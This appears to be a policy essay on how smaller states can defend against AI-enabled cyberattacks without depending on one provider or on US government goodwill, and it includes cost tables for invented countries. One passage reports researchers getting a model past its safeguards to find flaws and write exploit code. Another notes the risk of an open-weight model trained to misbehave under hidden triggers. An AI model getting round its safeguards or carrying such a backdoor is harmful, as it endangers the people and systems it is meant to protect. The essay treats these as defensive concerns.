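Countries depend on providers for information about new dangers as well as for access to models, and an announcement on 5 December 2026 showed how unevenly that information can spread. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, so weaknesses in it could expose bank transfers, passwords and software updates.

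The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards on the most sensitive American networks. The Record reports that the United States briefed Britain, whose cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

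Estonia's experience in 2017 shows why the missing names matter. Czech researchers warned the country that a flaw in a particular chip made the RSA keys on about 750,000 of its identity cards unsafe. Because Estonia knew which cards and keys were affected, it could move the cards to a different type of cryptography. It suspended the old certificates in November, about two months after the warning. If the warning had been as vague as the one in 2026, Estonia could not have known whether the replacement was safer.

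Other governments can still act on the December announcement. The post-quantum standards are public and free, so a country can move to them without knowing which older algorithms are weak. It can start by listing where it uses cryptography, then ask suppliers when their products will support the new standards. During the change, it can use old and new methods together so that an attacker has to break both.

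A rule that the cryptographer Michele Mosca popularised helps decide what to move first. A system is already in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its information must stay secret, *y* is how long the move will take, and *z* is how long it will be before an attacker can break the old cryptography. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them later. If a diplomatic message must stay secret for 20 years and the move will take four, the old method has to survive for 24 years. A one-time login code has to stay secret for minutes, so its system needs only about four years. The announcement implies that *z* is shorter than people thought for some algorithms, but countries that haven't had a briefing don't know which ones or by how much.

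The companies had a good reason for silence, because if they had named the weak algorithm, attackers would have known where to look. The order in which governments learned of the weakness is harder to defend to a country that wasn't told. For at least some days, an intelligence service that reads foreign communications knew of weaknesses in other countries' protection that those countries didn't know about.

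### Providers with other interests

The US government is in a similar position with software flaws. Leicht points out that an agency with a stock of zero-days has a motive to find out which of them a new model will expose, and perhaps to use them before they are patched. Leicht gives no example of an agency delaying a patch for this reason. But in the June settlement, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and advance copies of its reports on attackers. Lutnick's letter also mentions a commitment to report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac. A foreign customer is therefore buying from a company that has agreed to keep the US government unusually well informed.

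A second problem is that a provider can get into a dispute with its own government. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

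The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That risk should worry a foreign defence ministry much more than it worries the Pentagon, which can use courts and laws against an American company. The dispute also shows that customers can't count on a provider to shield them from the US government, even if it is willing to argue in public. Anthropic disagreed with the June order too, but it obeyed within hours.

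Some companies make such decisions without a government order. Ukraine has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since the first days of the Russian invasion. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to guide sea drones towards the Russian fleet. Musk later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

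A government can also use a company's service as leverage. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no comparable alternative and the connection mattered far more than the freedom it lost. This fits Morrow's trade-off quite well, except that a private citizen set some of the terms.

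### The case for restriction and its price

The US security case doesn't depend on the discovery that prompted the June order. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. One of those models was Chinese, so barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this skill from them.

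The case for restricting Mythos 5 is stronger. Its users face fewer safeguards, and each new partner adds people and computers through which a rival could reach the model. Two reported concerns were that unauthorised people had got into restricted models and that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, seemed to American officials to be too close to China. Even brief access could be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. A government that learns of a leak can't wait for months of talks with allies.

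Nationality is a crude test of who can be trusted. The order excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers and the people defending French hospitals from cyberattacks, but formally left American criminals eligible for access. It also stopped American companies from fixing their own software. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that such interruptions waste the time defenders have before Chinese models catch up.

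The same article makes the main argument for expecting better behaviour in future, which is that the United States loses trust and sales when it cuts off allies. Washington wants other countries to choose American AI over Chinese AI, and they have less reason to do so if their access can end overnight. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. It also points to French and German intelligence agencies that recently replaced the American data company Palantir with European suppliers, although these decisions probably had causes that predate the June order. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also retaliate, since they make equipment and parts that American AI companies need.

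This pressure is real, but it protects small states much less. Losing Germany as a customer would hurt an American company, while losing Vanuatu would make no visible difference to its revenue. A small country is safer if larger ones see its exclusion as a warning that they could be excluded too, but they may not. It is also unclear whether allied anger ended the June controls. In his letters, Lutnick credits Anthropic's new safeguards and its promises to the government, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

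Anthropic has asked for a process set out in law, with clear and transparent rules for when the government may block a model. Such rules would make withdrawal more predictable, but foreign customers would still have no say in them. So for the newest models, the first half of premise 6 is false if "reliable" means that the service will be available in a crisis. These models can still be worth buying to search for flaws, because an interruption of two or three weeks only delays that work. The risk is much greater for a hospital that depends on the same model to keep intruders out.

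## Ways to be safer without relying on one provider

A hospital that loses its AI model for three weeks can still treat patients if it has prepared for the loss. This is relevant to the second half of premise 6, that smaller countries have no other way to be safe. A government can limit the damage attacks do, run AI models itself, buy from several suppliers, bargain for firmer terms, pool resources with other countries or negotiate limits on attacks. Most of these still involve buying something, but they could ensure that no single company or government can leave the country undefended.

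### Reducing what an attack can achieve

An attack does less harm if the victim can restore its data quickly and work by hand in the meantime. The victim needs backups that an intruder with an administrator's password can't alter, for example on disks that staff disconnect after each copy. Staff also have to practise restoring data from these backups. Cutting unnecessary connections between systems limits how far an intruder can get, though an engineer may then have to drive to a pumping station instead of logging in.

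Suppose a tax office has a 10% chance each year of a destructive attack, and each day of closure costs $2 million. If recovery takes 20 days, the expected loss is $4 million a year. If tested backups cut recovery to 3 days, the expected loss falls to $600,000 a year. To save as much by keeping intruders out, the office would have to stop 85% of the attacks that now succeed.

Estonia is the best example of a small state that has worked this way for years. Each government agency keeps its own records, so a thief who breaks into one doesn't automatically get the others' files. The agencies exchange data in signed, encrypted messages through X-Road, which has been in use since 2001. The law requires companies that supply vital services, such as electricity, to plan how to keep working in an emergency. Volunteers from banks and technology companies train in a cyber unit of the national Defence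 League, which gives a country of 1.4 million people extra specialists in a crisis. Estonia also keeps copies of state data in Luxembourg in case the buildings that hold it at home are lost.

In 2007, floods of traffic disrupted Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites for weeks. In August 2022, after Estonia removed a Soviet tank monument, pro-Russian hackers launched what an Estonian official called the most extensive attacks since 2007, and most people didn't notice. This is only partial evidence that the measures work, because floods of traffic are easier to withstand than an intruder who wipes servers.

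This approach's main weakness is that it does little against theft and spying. In early 2024 a thief copied data on about 700,000 customers of an Estonian pharmacy chain's loyalty scheme, roughly half the country's population, and a backup can't make stolen data secret again. Backups can also contain an intruder's changes if the intruder was in the system for a year before doing any damage, as in Albania. A state that does nearly everything online also has fewer clerks who remember how to do the work on paper.

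### Running open-weight models at home

A government that downloads an open-weight model can use it to search its own software for flaws, read network logs and draft patches. Nobody can withdraw the copy, and the list of flaws it finds stays in the country. If a suitable server costs $400,000, lasts four years and uses $20,000 of electricity a year, the yearly cost is $120,000 plus pay for at least two people who can run it.

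An open-weight model is most useful for examining software that no foreign maker checks, like a locally written land registry. The model would be 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, but a gang that relies on open-weight models is equally far behind. The registry's owner also has the source code, which the gang usually lacks. The owner would still be at a disadvantage against an intelligence service with a better model.

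The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges organisations to start using available models, including open ones, to find flaws and detect attacks. *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that the EU is testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can and can't do.

Leicht doubts that anyone should rely on open models, because they are usually a generation behind and Chinese companies might stop publishing them once other countries depend on them. This objection is strong for a country that wants the best AI for its whole economy, but weaker for a ministry looking for old flaws, since the copy it already has would keep working. A more immediate concern is that a developer could have trained a model to behave badly in certain circumstances, and nobody can yet inspect its weights well enough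 to rule that out. The ministry can reduce this risk by running the model on machines without an internet connection and having people check its patches.

### Several suppliers, including Chinese ones

Leicht describes three dangers of relying on an AI supplier, and buying from several suppliers helps more with some than with others. A supplier may raise its prices or offer a worse product, which matters less if the customer can switch easily. It may also run short of computing power and serve other customers first. Since nobody can stockpile AI, the remedy is to have suppliers whose data centres are in different places. Finally, a supplier may cut a country off, for which Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses and a less advanced developer, such as France's Mistral, that allies could share as a fallback.

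A second supplier needn't cost much. A government that tests 50 networks a month would pay another $100,000 a year to repeat every test with a different company's model. It would also need software that lets its staff change models without rebuilding the rest of the system.

Adding a Chinese AI supplier would protect a country against an order from Washington that stopped every American company from supplying it. Chatham House recommends using AI from different countries as one of four strategies. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei all run research centres in Singapore, according to Atlas Institute (2025), which also warns that few countries have Singapore's wealth and position.

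Using a model hosted by a Chinese company exposes the customer's requests to Beijing instead of Washington. The customer may also lose access to American models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the security standards for restricted American models would inevitably cover ties to China. Running a downloaded Chinese model on isolated machines keeps the requests from Beijing, but American officials might still object.

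### Bargaining for guaranteed access

For countries that have something AI companies need, Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access", in which a country helps a company build a large data centre quickly and the company guarantees that country's market the same models as the American market. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht suggested offering about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.

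Speed is worth more to the company than cheap electricity or tax breaks. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, the delay would cost a gigawatt site over $5 billion, so a government that can issue permits and connect the site to the grid a year sooner has a lot to offer.

The guarantee is supposed to work partly through lobbying. A company with expensive buildings abroad, and contracts it doesn't want to break, has a reason to argue in Washington against cutting off the host country. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that AI companies would be powerless if the US government was determined to restrict a model. Leicht replied that these deals mainly protect against American businesses having access to a model when foreign ones don't. By that standard, the June shutdown of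 Fable 5 wasn't a breach, because Americans lost it too. Restricted cyber models, which matter most to cyber defence, would need a separate agreement on security standards, so a data centre deal protects access to them least.

No country had secured such a guarantee when Leicht gave the interview in June 2026. The United Arab Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import the chips. A gigawatt is also about as much electricity as a rich country of 1.5 million people uses on average, so a country that size would have to double its supply to host one.

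A country can instead bargain with a product that AI developers can't easily replace, a strategy Chatham House calls specialisation. Most small states have no such product, but the Netherlands could use ASML's chip-making machines. Withholding them would also hurt ASML and invite retaliation, so the threat is more credible if several countries make it together. Forethought suggests that middle powers could use America's need for allies in its competition with China, but admits that getting a reliable reward for their help is the hard part.

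### Pooling money and staff

Even very small countries can share emergency teams. Five island governments could keep an analyst on duty around the clock by contributing one person each. The Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, set up in 2018, already links government specialists across the region so they can share warnings. A shared team is least reliable when an attack hits all its members at once. Each government also has to trust the others with details of its own weaknesses.

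At the other extreme, a group of countries could build a frontier model together. No single country outside the United States and China could easily build one alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

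| Item in Leicht's estimate | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including a few founders on packages worth hundreds of millions each | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
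| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht offers these figures as informed guesses. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The first three together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so the project would take about 0.5% of that each year. Reed (2026) reports that Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

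Dependence on the United States may be a bigger obstacle than money, because the project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, to build a competitor to American models. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington blocks the chips. That would use up their best bargaining asset on one project. Even if everything went well, the first frontier model might arrive two years after the start.

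Leicht concludes that the project won't happen, because no treasury would risk so much on a speculative technology. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could be used to justify doing nothing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, favour starting with a few countries and expanding later. They point to distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on the same model. But Europe has only about a tenth of America's AI computing capacity, and nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques can train the largest models. The paper's strongest argument is that a country with its own model has a say in how that model is trained and tested, which no access agreement provides.

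Between these extremes is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this is no substitute for a frontier model, because a follower learns from models it can see and use, and a truly dangerous one would not be released. That argument is good if being first decides everything, but a ministry searching for flaws in its own software could still get a lot of use from a six-month-old model, especially if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. For cyber defence alone, a shared follower looks like a better use of money than the $500 billion project.

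### The EU's action plan

The EU has tried to combine several of these options in its action plan of 7 July 2026, which contains nine main actions but, according to The Record, has no legal force. The most important action for access is a European blueprint, due by the end of 2026, on who should get advanced cyber models and how. The blueprint should also cover what the EU will do if a company or foreign government withdraws a model, but it won't oblige any company to supply one. The Commission will consider buying access jointly with member states.

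Other actions would help even if access ended. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a platform for testing AI on simulated infrastructure, where participants bring their own model accounts and pay their own costs. A pilot campaign will match organisations that have skilled staff or AI tools with the maintainers of important open-source programs. This addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws, and users outside the EU would also get the patches. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps fix flaws.

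The plan is much less specific about building a European frontier model. The European Commission says this will take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly private money. By comparison, it lists €200 million in research funding for AI-based cybersecurity. Euronews (2026) observed that the plan exposed the EU's dependence, since Brussels still had to negotiate access with the United States. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe depends less on foreign models than on the infrastructure behind them.

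Progress since July has been mixed. ENISA could test Mythos 5 only about three months after Anthropic first granted access, and only for defensive work, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA didn't receive. In October the Commission's IT department was planning automated, AI-driven defences against high-risk attacks, as Stanciuc reported in *European Commission plans to use AI to respond faster to cyberattacks* (2026). Spending alone doesn't show that defences work, and Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026) reported that nobody had checked whether earlier spending was effective.

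If the EU, with 450 million people, had to wait three months for an outdated version, a small state bargaining alone can't expect better. The open-source repairs and the preparations for losing access are the parts of the plan most worth copying.

### Agreements to limit attacks and share warnings

Smaller countries would also be safer if powerful states attacked less. In 2015 a group of governments at the United Nations, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack computer emergency response teams. These rules are voluntary, as is the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence cut off power to part of Ukraine in December 2015, months after the agreement.

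An agreement between two powers can do somewhat better if both have something to lose. In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups fell, but the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

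Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government's written statement included it.

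The incident channel could stop one power from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. That would benefit everyone, but it wouldn't give a third country any warning or protect it from spying. Smaller states would benefit more if AI companies promised to tell all national response teams about a serious danger at the same time. To join, a government would need little more than a trustworthy contact who can be reached at night. The EU plan asks ENISA to explore sharing information about threats with AI companies.

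### Four possible futures

The option that deserves the most money depends partly on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published a matrix of four possible futures, based on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of cheap or open ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast, the gap is large and the United States restricts its best models. Countries then do best if they have something American developers need.

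The positions of the other three futures in the table below are inferred from their names. The strategies listed for them are judgements about what would work best under each combination.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Adopt for Advantage*: put cheap models to use widely and well | *Tiered Access*: meet the security standards for a trusted group of customers |
| **Fast progress** | *Transform or Die*: reorganise quickly around models that everyone can get | *Chokepoint World*: control something the leading developers need |

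Cyber skills were improving quickly, which put the world of late 2026 somewhere in the bottom row. The June restrictions pointed towards Chokepoint World, but the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro pointed away from it.

Winter-Levy and colleagues look for strategies that work in several possible futures, because nobody knows which one will arrive. They think controlling a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them, and that countries should otherwise keep their options open and guard against the most dangerous outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, since Taiwan would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in chips in the early 1980s. This advice suits South Korea better than Vanuatu. A country that can't acquire a chokepoint should put more weight on measures that help in every future, and tested backups are among the few that clearly do.

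### What three invented countries could afford

The table applies these options to three invented countries: a digital state, a middle-income state and an island. All figures are illustrative and, unless marked otherwise, in millions of dollars a year. Monitoring costs $15 a month for each government computer (30,000, 40,000 and 2,000 respectively). Each country tests its most important networks (100, 50 and 10) once a month with each of two hosted models, at $168 a run. The digital state runs four servers with open-weight models, the middle-income state runs one, and the island rents time on one.

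| | Rich digital state | Middle-income state | Island state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.5 million | 5 million | 300,000 |
| Size of economy | $45 billion | $60 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cyber defence staff | 250 | 80 | 6 |
| **Cyber defence budget** | **60.00** | **15.00** | **1.00** |
| Salaries | 25.00 | 2.40 | 0.15 |
| Backups, drills and separating systems | 12.00 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Monitoring by a company | 5.40 | 7.20 | 0.36 |
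| Open-weight models | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Tests with two hosted models | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **43.28** | **14.92** | **0.88** |
| Share of a joint frontier model, at 0.5% of the economy | 225 | 300 | 6 |

The digital state can afford everything except the joint model, which would cost nearly four times its whole cyber budget. It has almost $17 million left to replace old equipment or contribute to shared teams. If every American company cut it off, it would lose some of its tests, but it has enough specialists to rely more on its own servers.

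The middle-income state can barely afford the same package, and would have nothing left to replace the old controllers at its water utilities. Monitoring takes almost half its budget. Monitoring only the 15,000 most important computers would save $4.5 million a year. The state could also hire its own analysts. Fifteen people at $30,000 each would cost $450,000, plus software, and could keep three on duty at all times, though the best of them might leave for higher pay abroad.

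The island is short of people more than money. Its six specialists could keep one person on duty around the clock and do almost nothing else, so it has to get monitoring from a company, a neighbour or a shared regional team. Emergency help would probably come from a donor, as it did when Australia helped Vanuatu. But the island can choose a monitoring company that doesn't depend on a single American AI model, and keep paper forms and offline backups in case that company fails. It can make these preparations quite cheaply because it has few systems to protect.

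All three countries need outside suppliers, but each can avoid depending on a single one for its essential services. The second half of premise 6 is therefore false if being safe means that hospitals, tax systems and water supplies keep working through most attacks. It is closer to true if being safe means stopping a skilled foreign intelligence service from reading the foreign ministry's email, though no provider can guarantee that either.
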